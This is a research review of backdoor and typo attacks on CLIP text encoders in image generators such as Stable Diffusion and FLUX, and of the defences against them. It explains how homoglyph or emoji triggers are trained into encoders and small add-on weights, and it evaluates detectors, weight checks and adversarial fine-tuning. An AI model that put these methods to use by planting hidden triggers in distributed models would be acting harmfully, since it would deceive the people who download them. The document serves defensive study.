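The title *Rickrolling the Artist* refers to an internet prank in which a link unexpectedly leads to a Rick Astley music video. In the paper's main example, Stable Diffusion generates an image of Rick Astley when a prompt about a boat on a lake contains a Cyrillic "o" instead of a Latin one.

The attacker wants a prompt without the trigger to get almost the same embedding as before, so that its picture doesn't change. A prompt with the trigger should get the embedding that the clean encoder would give to a target text, such as "A white teapot". The denoiser then works normally and draws a teapot. In a second version of the attack, the trigger only adds an attribute, such as a watercolour style, and the rest of the prompt still affects the picture.

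Struppek and colleagues altered the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and left everything else untouched. These are averages for five encoders, each with one backdoor that replaces the whole picture:

| Measure | Clean encoder | Both aims | Second aim only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of prompts with the trigger to the target text | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of clean prompts to their original embeddings | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
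| FID on clean prompts (lower is better) | 17.05 | 17.54 | 155.49 |
| Accuracy at recognising ImageNet-V2 photographs | 69.82% | 69.24% | 2.21% |

Without the first aim, as the last column shows, the trigger works almost perfectly, but the encoder becomes useless for everything else, so the victim would notice immediately.

The pictures also changed as intended. For each backdoor, Struppek and colleagues put one trigger into each of 100 captions and used a clean CLIP model to score how closely the resulting pictures matched the target text. The average score was 0.308, about the same as when clean Stable Diffusion received target texts directly (0.303, over a larger set of targets). When training left out the second aim, the score was only 0.157.

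The choice of trigger made little difference, as Greek, Korean and Armenian look-alikes of "o" worked as well as the Cyrillic one, and so did emojis. One encoder could hold 32 backdoors, each with its own trigger. The triggers still worked in the examples shown, although the embeddings of triggered prompts matched their targets less closely. The same encoder also misdirected an image search engine without further changes.

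The backdoor sometimes left traces of the original prompt in the picture, especially when the trigger was in an extra keyword. This may be because CLIP's text encoder is causal, so a trigger late in the prompt leaves the vectors of the earlier words nearly normal.

Struppek and colleagues point out that a developer can use the same method to make an encoder ignore an unwanted word, by setting that word as the trigger and an empty text as its replacement. This works only for the chosen words, so a model whose encoder ignores "bicycle" might still produce a bicycle for "cyclist". *Buster* (2024) develops the idea into a safeguard against explicit content and reports that it removes at least 91.2% of such content while preserving the quality of harmless pictures.

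### Damage to clean prompts

Even when similarity on clean prompts averages 0.98, a few of those prompts can be seriously damaged. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, planted a backdoor whose trigger turns pictures black and white. When they asked for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, they got a colour picture.

They compared 120 prompts related to the target style with 120 neutral ones, using the same starting noise for the clean and the altered encoder. As a measure of drift, they used

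$$1 - \cos\left(\tau_{\text{clean}}(x),\, \tau_{\text{altered}}(x)\right),$$

which is 0 if the encoder treats the prompt $x$ exactly as before. The average drift was 9.4 times as large for black-and-white prompts as for neutral ones. For a backdoor that blurs pictures, it was 3.2 times as large for prompts about blur. The CLIP scores of the black-and-white prompts also fell significantly more than those of the neutral prompts, in some cases by about 0.10.

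General tests don't detect this because they contain few such prompts. If one prompt in 100 asks for a black-and-white picture and the CLIP score for each of these falls by 0.10, the average score falls by only 0.001.

The evidence is much weaker for objects. With a dog as the target, drift was 1.5 times as large for related prompts as for unrelated ones, but CLIP scores did not differ significantly. Chen and Zhu still see damage among the worst-affected prompts. At the 5th percentile, scores fell by 0.026 for related prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones, but at the 1st percentile the unrelated prompts did slightly worse. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show much.

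### Do extra encoders protect the generator?

Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders: the CLIP ViT-L/14 of the first version, a larger CLIP encoder known as CLIP-G, and T5-XXL. One might expect two clean encoders to outweigh an altered one. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, tested this with the Rickrolling method, using a Cyrillic "o" as the trigger and four kinds of target. They looked for the smallest set of encoders that worked as well as altering all three. They then repeated the attack on that set with small add-on weights, leaving the original weights unchanged:

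| Target | Example | Encoders altered | Success with add-on weights | Size of add-on, as a share of all three encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | any prompt becomes "A white teapot" | all three | 99% | 0.20% |
| Object | a dog becomes a cup | CLIP-G | 99% | 0.11% |
| Style | a picture becomes a pencil sketch | both CLIP encoders | 100% | 0.14% |
| Action | pointing becomes holding | both CLIP encoders | 77% | 0.14% |

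The shares look tiny partly because the total includes T5-XXL, which is very large. The add-on for the object attack has 6.3 million parameters, which is 0.11% of all three encoders but 0.9% of CLIP-G, the only encoder it alters. Either way, the attacker only needs to train and distribute a small add-on.

The extra encoders gave some protection against attacks that replace the whole picture. Altering both CLIP encoders succeeded in 70% of cases, and altering T5-XXL as well raised this to 98%. An attacker could swap an object by altering CLIP-G alone, so the extra encoders did not protect against that attack.

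The trigger's position may explain much of this difference. In the object attack, the Cyrillic letter is inside the word "dog", so the two clean encoders receive a misspelled word and may not recognize it as "dog". In the whole-picture attack, the letter is in a randomly chosen word, and the clean encoders can still process the rest of the prompt. Chen and colleagues don't report how often unaltered Stable Diffusion 3 still draws a dog when "dog" contains the Cyrillic letter. Without that figure, we can't tell whether CLIP-G outweighs the other two encoders or whether those two have little information about the dog to contribute.

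*TWIST* avoids this problem in a test on FLUX, which combines CLIP with T5-XXL. The trigger was the correctly spelt word "dog", and altering only T5 turned the dog into a cat in 95% of pictures. So a clean second encoder doesn't reliably protect a generator, even when the encoder can process the trigger word. The result might differ in a generator that relies less on T5.

The success rates for Stable Diffusion 3 come from small tests, with 50 captions for the whole-picture and style attacks. The 77% for actions is also hard to interpret, because the study gives no figure for how often the generator draws those actions when a prompt asks for them directly. FID on clean prompts changed little, from 24.5 for the unaltered model to between 24.3 and 25.0 with the add-ons. The CLIP scores on clean prompts are less informative, because even the unaltered model scores only around 0.15. That is about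 half of what other studies report for matching pictures, so the calculation probably differs.

The attack in *TWIST* edits a single layer of the encoder, takes 25 seconds, and requires no training data. Its average success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 91.0%, about the same as the Rickrolling method's 90.4% in the same tests. The paper's claim of a 78% improvement refers to a different attack, which edits the denoiser. The backdoor often still worked after users installed their own add-ons. Success averaged 88% with five add-ons unrelated to the target and 64% with five related to it, but one of the related add-ons disabled the backdoor completely.

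### Detecting a trigger

Most detectors check each prompt as the generator runs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues presented an early one, *T2IShield*, in 2024. It uses the denoiser's cross-attention, where they found that a trigger makes the attention maps of different words look alike.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, instead learn what normal image generation looks like. (This is a different team from the one behind *TWIST*.) Their method, NDDL, condenses the denoiser's attention, the latent and the estimated noise at each step $t$ into a short vector $r_t$ with $d$ entries. A small network, trained only on clean prompts, predicts the next vector, $\hat r_{t+1}$. The error is

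$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert r_{t+1} - \hat r_{t+1} \rVert^2 .$$

The program averages this error over short runs of steps and flags the prompt if the largest average is much higher than for clean prompts. To find the trigger, it replaces each word in turn with a neutral one and checks whether the error drops.

Li and colleagues compared five detectors on the Rickrolling backdoor. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they used 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 with a trigger, so guessing would give 50%:

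| Detector | Needs access to the model's internals | Accuracy, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Accuracy, Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | no | 62.0% | 42.2% |
| T2IShield | yes | 85.5% | – |
| NaviT2I | yes | 88.0% | 83.8% |
| STEDF | yes | 96.2% | – |
| NDDL | yes | 98.2% | 91.2% |

NDDL also identified the exact trigger in 96.0% of prompts when the trigger was a special character, and in 89.2% when it was a whole sentence.

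A detector with 98.2% accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has a trigger and the detector is wrong 1.8% of the time on both kinds of prompt. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would catch 98 of the 100 with a trigger but also flag about 1,800 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 20 would be real.

Methods that examine only the denoiser may also be unable to detect an encoder backdoor that reproduces the target's embedding exactly. If the target were a teapot, the denoiser would receive the same vectors as for an ordinary prompt about a teapot, and would behave normally. These detectors probably work on encoder backdoors because the embeddings don't match exactly.

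UFID needs only the pictures, so customers of a closed service can use it, but it did worse than guessing on Stable Diffusion 3.5. UFID assumes that prompts with a trigger keep producing similar pictures. *BlackMirror* (2026) points out that newer backdoors often control only part of the picture and let the rest vary. It therefore looks for content that doesn't match the prompt, then checks whether the same mismatch recurs when the prompt changes.

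Another approach disables the trigger without detecting it. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) makes small changes to every prompt, such as dropping a letter from "beautiful" or translating "white cat" as "white gato". *PEPPER* (2025) found that simple synonyms often fail to disable a backdoor, while longer and more detailed prompts weaken it. It therefore rewrites the prompt in quite different words that describe a similar picture, and adds unobtrusive details. Both methods also change clean prompts, so they risk altering the pictures those prompts produce.

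### Checking the weights

Struppek and colleagues advise users to check where their models come from. Users of Stable Diffusion 1 can also compare their text encoder's weights with those of OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The weights should be the same, because CompVis kept OpenAI's encoder frozen. If the developer publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, users can compare it with the hash of the file they downloaded.

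A harmless change of file format or numerical precision also changes the hash, so if the hashes differ, the user can compare the weights directly, or give both encoders the same prompts and compare the embeddings. Rounding should leave the cosine similarity extremely close to 1. The similarity of 0.98 in the Rickrolling experiment reflects a change too small to notice in the pictures, but it would stand out in this comparison, even if the user didn't know the trigger. Comparing the weights would also reveal the single layer that *TWIST* edits. If the encoder fails the check, the user can replace it with the original.

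This doesn't work for deliberately retrained encoders, such as many of those on sharing sites, because they are supposed to differ from the original. The same applies to add-ons, which can contain their own backdoors. A comparison can still show which prompts the retraining affected most, and a large drift in an area unrelated to its stated purpose would be suspicious. Scanning prompts for non-Latin letters is an easy added precaution, but as Struppek and colleagues note, it misses triggers such as emojis and acronyms.

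## Can the text encoder be made robust?

Further training can make CLIP's text encoder less sensitive to altered characters, and Stable Diffusion can use the retrained encoder without changes to the denoiser. The protection is only partial, since in the main test three altered characters did about as much damage after retraining as two did before. The training also doesn't cover added or replaced words. Spelling correction needs fewer resources than retraining, but researchers have tested it on Stable Diffusion prompts only against random typos.

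The retraining method is adversarial fine-tuning, which alters each training text to do as much harm as possible, then adjusts the encoder so that the alteration does less. In their 2024 survey, Zhang, Hu and colleagues noted a lack of defences against prompts with small errors, such as five added characters. *Robustness in Both Domains*, by Abad Rocamora and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025), presented such a defence, called LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning). The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other.

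### Keeping the original embedding

Write $f_0$ for the original encoder, whose weights stay fixed, and $f_\theta$ for the copy in training. For each caption $S_i$ in the training data, LEAF considers a set $N(S_i)$ of altered versions and solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{S_i' \in N(S_i)} \lVert f_0(S_i) - f_\theta(S_i') \rVert^2 .$$

The inner part searches for the altered caption $S_i'$ whose embedding is furthest from the original caption's, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that distance. The standard version allows one edit per caption and, to preserve the meaning, excludes edits that create a new English word.

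The formula trains the new encoder $f_\theta$ to match the original CLIP's embedding of the correct caption. The denoiser learned to generate images from the original CLIP's embeddings, so it can keep using them. If the formula only required $f_\theta$ to give a caption and its misspelling the same embedding, an encoder that gave every text the same embedding would satisfy it perfectly.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this on sentences from news articles. A one-character attack that could not create new English words shifted the original ViT-L/14 embedding by a squared distance of 58.4. With the retrained encoder, the altered sentence was 23.6 from the original embedding. When the attack could create new words, the distance was 82.6 before retraining and 41.7 after. Retraining also moved the embeddings of unaltered sentences, but only by 6.8.

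The argument about the denoiser has a gap, because $f$ produces only the pooled embedding, while Stable Diffusion uses all 77 vectors. Nothing in the formula directly keeps the word vectors in place. In practice, they seem to stay close enough for ordinary prompts. The average CLIP score of pictures from unaltered captions fell from 31.5 to 31.0 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 31.9 to 31.8 in SDXL with both of its encoders retrained. (CLIP scores in this section are multiplied by 100.)

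### Finding a harmful typo quickly

LEAF has to find a harmful edit for every caption at every training step, so the search must be fast. The caption "A black bicycle against a brick wall" has 36 characters. One edit can replace any of these or insert a new character in any of the 37 gaps before, between and after them, so there are 73 places to edit. Each place can take any of 69 characters, which gives about 5,000 possible edits. LEAF tests only 100 of them, in two rounds of 50.

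In the first round, the program picks places at random, tries a space in each, and keeps the place where the space does the most harm. In the second round, it tries random characters in that place and keeps the worst. Here is an example with three tries per round and invented losses:

| Round | Altered part of the prompt | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "bic cle" | 30 |
| 1 | "b ick" | 18 |
| 1 | a second space after "black" | 0 |
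| 2 | "bicicle" | 9 |
| 2 | "bicqcle" | 34 |
| 2 | "bic#cle" | 41 |

The program would choose "bic#cle" and adjust the weights so that the prompt containing it gets an embedding closer to the original one.

The obvious alternative was Charmer, a stronger character attack from 2024. In its thorough setting, Charmer would need roughly 1,450 tests for this prompt and more for a longer one, which makes it awkward to process many captions of different lengths at once. On a small version of CLIP, attacking a batch of 128 captions took 118 seconds with Charmer and 3.2 seconds with LEAF. After one pass through the training data, the encoders trained with Charmer and LEAF were almost equally robust, with accuracies of 60.2% and 59.8% under attack.

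The full training goes through 80,000 captions 30 times, or 18,750 batches. At those speeds, the attacks alone would take almost 26 days with Charmer and 17 hours with LEAF.

### How much the retrained encoder withstands

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the retrained ViT-L/14 on two tasks other than image generation. In the first, CLIP sorts news articles from AG-News into four topics by comparing each text with one picture per topic. In the second, retrieval, CLIP searches a collection of photographs for the one that belongs to a caption, which the attacker has altered to resemble an unrelated sentence. The retrieval figures measure how often CLIP ranks the right photograph first.

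| Task | Characters altered | Original text encoder | LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0 | 78.7% | 78.0% |
| News topics | 1 | 44.5% | 63.2% |
| Retrieval | 0 | 49.1% | 48.7% |
| Retrieval | 1 | 37.3% | 45.1% |
| Retrieval | 2 | 30.7% | 40.2% |

In both columns, the news figures come from a CLIP with an adversarially fine-tuned image encoder. With OpenAI's ordinary image encoder, accuracy under attack rose from 44.7% to 60.1%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on fine-tuning the image encoder.

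More than half of the improvement on news topics came from training on random typos, which raised accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 54.4% without reducing accuracy on ImageNet photographs. Searching for harmful typos to train on added another 8.8 percentage points.

Results on film reviews were much worse. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones, so guessing would be right half the time. A single altered character reduced accuracy to 6.8% with the original CLIP and 23.2% with the retrained one. The attacker could create new words in this test, so some edits may have changed the review's meaning.

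For image generation, the team altered captions from COCO and measured how well the pictures matched the original captions. These are the average CLIP scores:

| Characters altered | Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | Stable Diffusion 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
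| 3 | 19.45 | 22.59 | 21.45 | 24.69 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

When two characters are altered, LEAF recovers about a quarter of the loss in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about a third in SDXL. The benefit is small when only one character is altered. In that case, on a second set of captions, Flickr30k, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored slightly higher with its original encoder (30.72) than with LEAF's (30.37).

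These tests are fairly demanding because the team ran the attack afresh against each encoder, which let the attacker look for typos that still worked despite the defence. But the attack used only the pooled embedding, which is also what LEAF trains. An attacker who generates pictures during the search, as Gao and colleagues did, might find prompts that spoil the picture while barely changing the pooled embedding.

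With Stable Diffusion 1.5, retraining the text encoder helped the pooled embedding more than it helped the pictures. Under the original encoder, altering one character reduced the similarity between the original and altered captions to 0.56, and the pictures scored 27.53. Under the retrained encoder, altering three characters left a slightly higher similarity, 0.60, but the pictures scored only 22.59. One possible cause is that the training doesn't directly protect the word vectors, so the altered characters still distort them. The two similarities may also not be comparable, because retraining can push the embeddings of different texts closer together.

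Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe a related problem with images in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026). They altered pictures of animals to lower their CLIP score against "A photo of a" plus the animal's name. Every alteration lowered that score, but only 64.8% also lowered a score based on richer descriptions of the animals, and only 28.6% did when those descriptions were compared with separate parts of each picture. An attack that lowers one score can therefore fail to lower another, and an encoder trained on such attacks may be robust only by the measure that was attacked.

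### A weakness at the spaces

LEAF's first round almost never detects that replacing a space with a letter would do harm, because it tests a position by putting a space there, which changes nothing if the position already holds one. Edits that join two words, such as "blackqbicycle", should therefore be rare in training.

Attacks that succeed against the retrained encoder often replace a space with a letter. *Robustness in Both Domains* prints 20 altered captions for each encoder, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, with two edits per caption. Such replacements make up 2 of the 40 edits against the original encoder and 17 of the 40 against the retrained one, where they produce strings such as "Aqkitchen" and "playerein".

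The blind spot may not be the only cause. Joining two words damages both at once, so it may be the best attack left once edits inside words have lost much of their effect. Repeating the training with a letter as the test character in the first round would show how much the blind spot matters and take no extra computation.

### What the retraining costs

Retraining only the text encoder lowered accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 76.4% to 73.4%. The pictures and the image encoder hadn't changed, so the loss must come from less distinct embeddings for the 1,000 class names. But OpenCLIP's larger ViT-H/14 lost only 0.2 points, from 77.2% to 77.0%, while its accuracy under attack at classifying news topics rose from 37.6% to 50.2%.

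Training becomes much more expensive in this sense if edits may create new English words. These results start from a CLIP with a retrained image encoder:

| Training of the text encoder | ImageNet accuracy | News topics, one character altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 44.5% |
| One edit, no new words | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| One edit, any | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| Two edits, any | 53.3% | 67.8% |

Dropping the rule against new words during training raises accuracy under attack by 3 points but lowers accuracy on ImageNet by 7. ImageNet accuracy probably falls because the training then includes changes such as "bear" to "beer", so the encoder has to give a text about beer the embedding of a text about a bear. Consistent with this, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the embeddings of ten class names moved closer together as they strengthened this unrestricted training attack.

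The same conflict limits adversarial fine-tuning against word-level attacks. The LEAF team left these attacks out because they often change the meaning of a text. If a user adds "and a feather" to a prompt about a salmon, the encoder should register the feather. Training it to ignore the addition would stop Stable Diffusion from drawing feathers when people want them.

### Making an erased concept stay erased

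Developers sometimes want to remove a concept from a generator, such as a particular painter's style. In an earlier project, *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained the same kind of encoder to keep altered prompts from bringing the concept back. They named the method AdvUnlearn.

It builds on an earlier erasure method, ESD, which turns classifier-free guidance around. With $\epsilon_0$ for the original model's noise estimate and $c$ for the concept, ESD trains the model to produce

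$$\epsilon_0(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\left(\epsilon_0(z_t, c) - \epsilon_0(z_t, \varnothing)\right),$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for an empty prompt and $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose the estimate for one number in the latent is 0.10 without text and 0.14 with "Van Gogh". With $\eta = 1$, the model learns to answer "Van Gogh" with 0.06, so the prompt now leads away from the style.

AdvUnlearn adds a search for an altered prompt $c^*$ that brings the concept back, and trains the model to erase the concept for that prompt as well. A second term protects everything else:

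$$L = L_{\text{ESD}}(c^*) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tilde c) - \epsilon_0(z_t, \tilde c) \rVert^2\right].$$

The prompts $\tilde c$ come from a list of 243 simple prompts, such as "a photo of" plus an object, from which a language model had removed anything related to the erased concept. The second term serves the same purpose as LEAF's comparison with the original encoder, but it compares the denoiser's noise estimates instead of text embeddings. AdvUnlearn therefore needs the denoiser during training, unlike LEAF.

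Here are some of the results for harmless concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose FID was 16.70 before any erasure:

| Erased concept | Method | Attacks that brought it back | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | UCE | 96% | 16.31 |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | 36% | 18.71 |
| Van Gogh's style | AdvUnlearn | 2% | 16.96 |
| Church | ESD | 60% | 20.95 |
| Church | AdvUnlearn | 6% | 18.06 |

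The test of AdvUnlearn was realistic because the attacker worked against the retrained model and used a different search from the one in training. The samples are small, though, and the 6% for churches is only three successes in 50 prompts. A stronger attack still recovered erased objects and styles in 24% to 48% of tests.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also compared training the text encoder with training the denoiser. When they erased explicit content, attacks succeeded in 64.8% of cases after they trained the denoiser and 21.1% after they trained the text encoder, with almost the same FID. This is rare direct evidence that the encoder is the better place to intervene. However, the experiment tested the recovery of an erased concept, so the result may not apply to typos in ordinary prompts.

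The retrained encoder also worked in other generators built around the same CLIP model. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reduced the success rate of attacks on explicit content from 95.7% to 16.2%. It helped less in two customised models, DreamShaper and Protogen, where attacks still succeeded in 61.3% and 43.0% of cases.

AdvUnlearn's training searches only for prompts that revive the erased concept, and its tests of picture quality use unaltered captions. This doesn't show that the encoder copes better with misspelt prompts in general, so a typo in "bicycle" could do as much damage as before.

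### Was LEAF the first?

Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained both of CLIP's encoders on altered inputs in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, and AdvUnlearn trained the text encoder on adversarial prompts the following month. *Robustness in Both Domains* came later, so its claim to be "the first adversarial finetuning study of CLIP text encoders" is wrong as it stands.

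Zhou and colleagues altered pictures, replaced single words in their labels, and trained CLIP to match each altered label with the unaltered picture and each altered picture with the unaltered label. On ImageNet, accuracy under word replacement by an attacker with full access to the model rose from 13.7% to 41.3%. Accuracy without an attack also rose, from 59.2% to 67.8%, because the training also used ImageNet.

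However, average accuracy without an attack fell from 63.1% to 54.6% across 15 datasets, including ImageNet. The attack also tended to replace the class name, so some altered labels may have named something else.

This is nevertheless evidence that adversarial fine-tuning can work for single words, which LEAF left out. It's unclear whether an image generator would benefit, because Zhou and colleagues tested only classification and retrieval. The training only keeps texts and pictures matched with each other, so both encoders can drift away from the original CLIP together. Stable Diffusion's denoiser might then receive vectors it was never trained to use.

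A narrower version of LEAF's claim is true, because neither of the two earlier projects trained the encoder to resist character edits in ordinary prompts while keeping its embeddings close to the originals.

### Correcting the prompt instead

A spelling corrector can repair a prompt before it reaches CLIP, without retraining the encoder. In *ProTIP*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested three correction tools with Stable Diffusion. They defined a prompt's robustness as the share of random typos that don't noticeably change how well the pictures match the prompt. For each typo, they used a statistical test to decide whether the resulting pictures had lower CLIP scores than pictures from the clean prompt.

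Even without a corrector, most random typos did no detectable harm. For one prompt with errors in 10% of its words, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was robust to 347 of 400 typos. All three correctors tended to improve robustness over 36 prompts, and Autocorrect helped most.

*ProTIP* counts a typo only if CLIP's text encoder still encodes the altered prompt similarly to the original, so its test excludes the typos that change the encoder's output most. The typos are also random, whereas an attacker who can run the same spelling corrector could look for a misspelling that it changes to the wrong word, such as "bqat" to "beat" instead of "boat".

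According to *Robustness in Both Domains*, earlier work by its lead author found that attackers can easily break defences based on typo correction. That work concerned language models, and *ProTIP* doesn't repeat the test for image generators. A corrector also probably won't catch a typo that forms a real word, such as Gao and colleagues' "read ball", and it may "correct" unusual names the user typed on purpose.

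*SoK* (2024) reports a more difficult test of a correction tool, on retrieval. The attacker replaced one word in the text and altered the pixels of the picture, choosing the two changes together. The best defence combined the spelling and grammar checker LanguageTool with JPEG compression of the pictures, and reached only about 50% accuracy. This is weak evidence about LanguageTool alone, since the altered pictures may account for much of the failure. But a grammar checker is unlikely to flag a replacement word that fits the sentence.

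*Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* proposes randomly rewording prompts to defend against backdoors. This might also disrupt an adversarial ending that depends on exact characters. An attacker can't predict the exact rewording, but can search for prompts that still work after many random rewordings. Anyone relying on this defense against altered prompts would first need to test it against such a search.

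### Cleaning embeddings and editing weights

Another idea is to leave the encoder unchanged and clean its output by moving a suspicious embedding back towards those of ordinary prompts. This is plausible for a known disturbance. Struppek and colleagues reproduced the effect of a foreign letter by adding a fixed difference to the embedding, so subtracting that difference might remove the effect. For an unknown typo, the program would have to estimate which part of the embedding is damage and which part comes from an unusual request. None of the studies discussed here tests this kind of cleaning on altered prompts, whether or not the attacker knows about it.

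Editing a few weights is faster than retraining, but the available test suggests it gives little protection against attacks. UCE, the method in the first row of the AdvUnlearn table, calculates the new weights with a formula. It preserved picture quality very well, but 96% of attacks brought back Van Gogh's style.

The number of weights trained may matter less than how they are trained. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that adversarially training only the first layer of the text encoder gave satisfactory robustness when they erased an object or a style, but not when they erased explicit content. Training only one layer with LEAF would show whether that is also enough for robustness to typos.

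## Do the attacks carry over to generators with other text encoders?

Attacks prepared on CLIP alone are probably much less effective against newer image generators. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 (both 2024) combine CLIP with T5, while Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 (both 2025) don't contain CLIP at all. Attacks that use ordinary words depend less on the encoder. In tests on four video generators, one well-chosen word did roughly as much damage to models with T5 or Llama as to a model with CLIP. However, nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of attacks on generators that differ only in their text encoder.

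### How CLIP's part has shrunk

| Generator | Encoders that supply a vector per token | Source of the pooled embedding | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | none | 77 |
| SDXL | two CLIP encoders | the larger CLIP encoder | 77 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL | both CLIP encoders | 77 for CLIP, 256 for T5 |
| FLUX.1 | T5-XXL | CLIP | 512 for T5 |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) | none | 4,096 |
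| FLUX.2 | Mistral-3 (24 billion parameters) | none | 512 by default |

Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) introduced Stable Diffusion 3 in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. They note that a pooled embedding keeps only coarse information about the prompt, so their denoiser also receives a vector per token. During training, they dropped each of the three text encoders independently 46.3% of the time so that users could leave out any of them when generating images. All three were therefore missing in about 10% of cases, and in about 36% the denoiser was trained with one or both CLIP encoders but without T5.

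Human raters compared Stable Diffusion 3 images made with and without T5. The version without T5 won 50% of the comparisons for looks, 46% for following the prompt, and 38% for text within the image. So CLIP still supplies most of what the model needs for many prompts.

FLUX.1 gives CLIP a smaller role. Its developer, Black Forest Labs, has not published a technical description, so Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, reconstructed the design from the source code. T5 supplies all the per-token vectors. CLIP supplies one pooled embedding, which the program adds to the embeddings of the step number and the guidance strength. With $y$ for the sum and $s$ for the denoiser's vectors, the denoiser uses $y$ to scale and shift them:

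$$\text{Mod}(s, y) = \alpha(y)\cdot s + \beta(y).$$

The same $y$ applies to the whole picture, so CLIP can influence the picture's general character but cannot directly affect one region differently from another.

For FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs replaced both encoders with a vision-language model, which is a language model that can also take images as input. This model has about 195 times as many parameters as the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1. According to Hugging Face's *Flux2* documentation, the generator takes its text vectors from three of the model's intermediate layers, and a smaller variant called klein uses the language model Qwen3 instead.

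Developers say they chose other text encoders for their understanding and features. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives three reasons for choosing Qwen2.5-VL: its training had already aligned language with images, it kept strong language skills, and it accepts images as input, which Qwen-Image needs for editing. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) credits its encoder with "real world knowledge and contextual understanding". *oboro* (2025) attributes the earlier move to T5 to CLIP's difficulty with complex syntax and written text. None of these reasons concerns altered prompts, although Saharia and colleagues had found that raters preferred T5 to CLIP on misspelt prompts too.

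*GRAN-TED* reports that the field has converged on large language models. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for building an image generator, compares several newer encoders and finds better results with two T5Gemma models than with two Qwen3-VL models. CLIP is therefore disappearing from new open designs, although other generators released in 2026 may still include it. People still use it when they run Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX.1.

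### What an attack prepared on CLIP can still reach

Every encoder in the generator receives the text altered by an attack prepared on CLIP, so if the search adds five odd characters to a prompt, T5 also encodes them. But the search chose those characters for their effect on CLIP, so for T5 they are closer to random characters, which hardly affected Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The tokenisers also differ. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 entries, T5's has about 32,000, and one Llama-based model's has 128,000, so another tokeniser may not split a string in the same harmful way that CLIP's does. Unlike CLIP, T5 also distinguishes capitals from lower-case letters.

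An ending that means something should carry over better. "WALL-E" would presumably affect any encoder whose training data mentioned the film. An attack such as "bic)cle" is an intermediate case, because it breaks up the word for most tokenisers, but a large language model has been trained on many misspellings and may still recognise it.

In Stable Diffusion 3, an attack on CLIP can disturb the two pooled embeddings and 77 of the 333 text positions. The other 256 come from T5 and still describe the original picture fairly well. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that T5's attention maps usually matched words to regions more precisely than CLIP's. It also found that, inside the denoiser, text positions attend mostly to themselves, so damage to CLIP's vectors may not spread far into T5's. But the ratings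 without T5 suggest that the denoiser relies on CLIP a good deal, so T5 probably weakens the attack without stopping it.

A second CLIP encoder does little to stop an attack. *Robustness in Both Domains* attacked both of SDXL's encoders at once by averaging their losses. Prompt length matters more in Stable Diffusion 3, where text added to the end of a prompt reaches only T5 if the prompt already fills CLIP's 75 usable token positions.

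For FLUX.1, there is a measurement of how much CLIP matters. Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, set the pooled embedding to zero in FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version of the model. They used 1,000 short prompts (10 tokens) and 1,000 long ones (77 tokens). ImageReward is a model that predicts human preferences:

| Encoders in use | CLIP score, short | ImageReward, short | CLIP score, long | ImageReward, long |
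|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP and T5 | 30.1 | 6.2 | 33.1 | 10.3 |
| T5 only | 29.0 | 4.5 | 32.8 | 10.4 |
| CLIP only | 28.9 | 1.5 | 30.7 | 2.4 |

CLIP makes almost no difference for long prompts, so an attack on it probably has little effect there. It makes some difference for short prompts, which are also the easiest to attack in Stable Diffusion 1.

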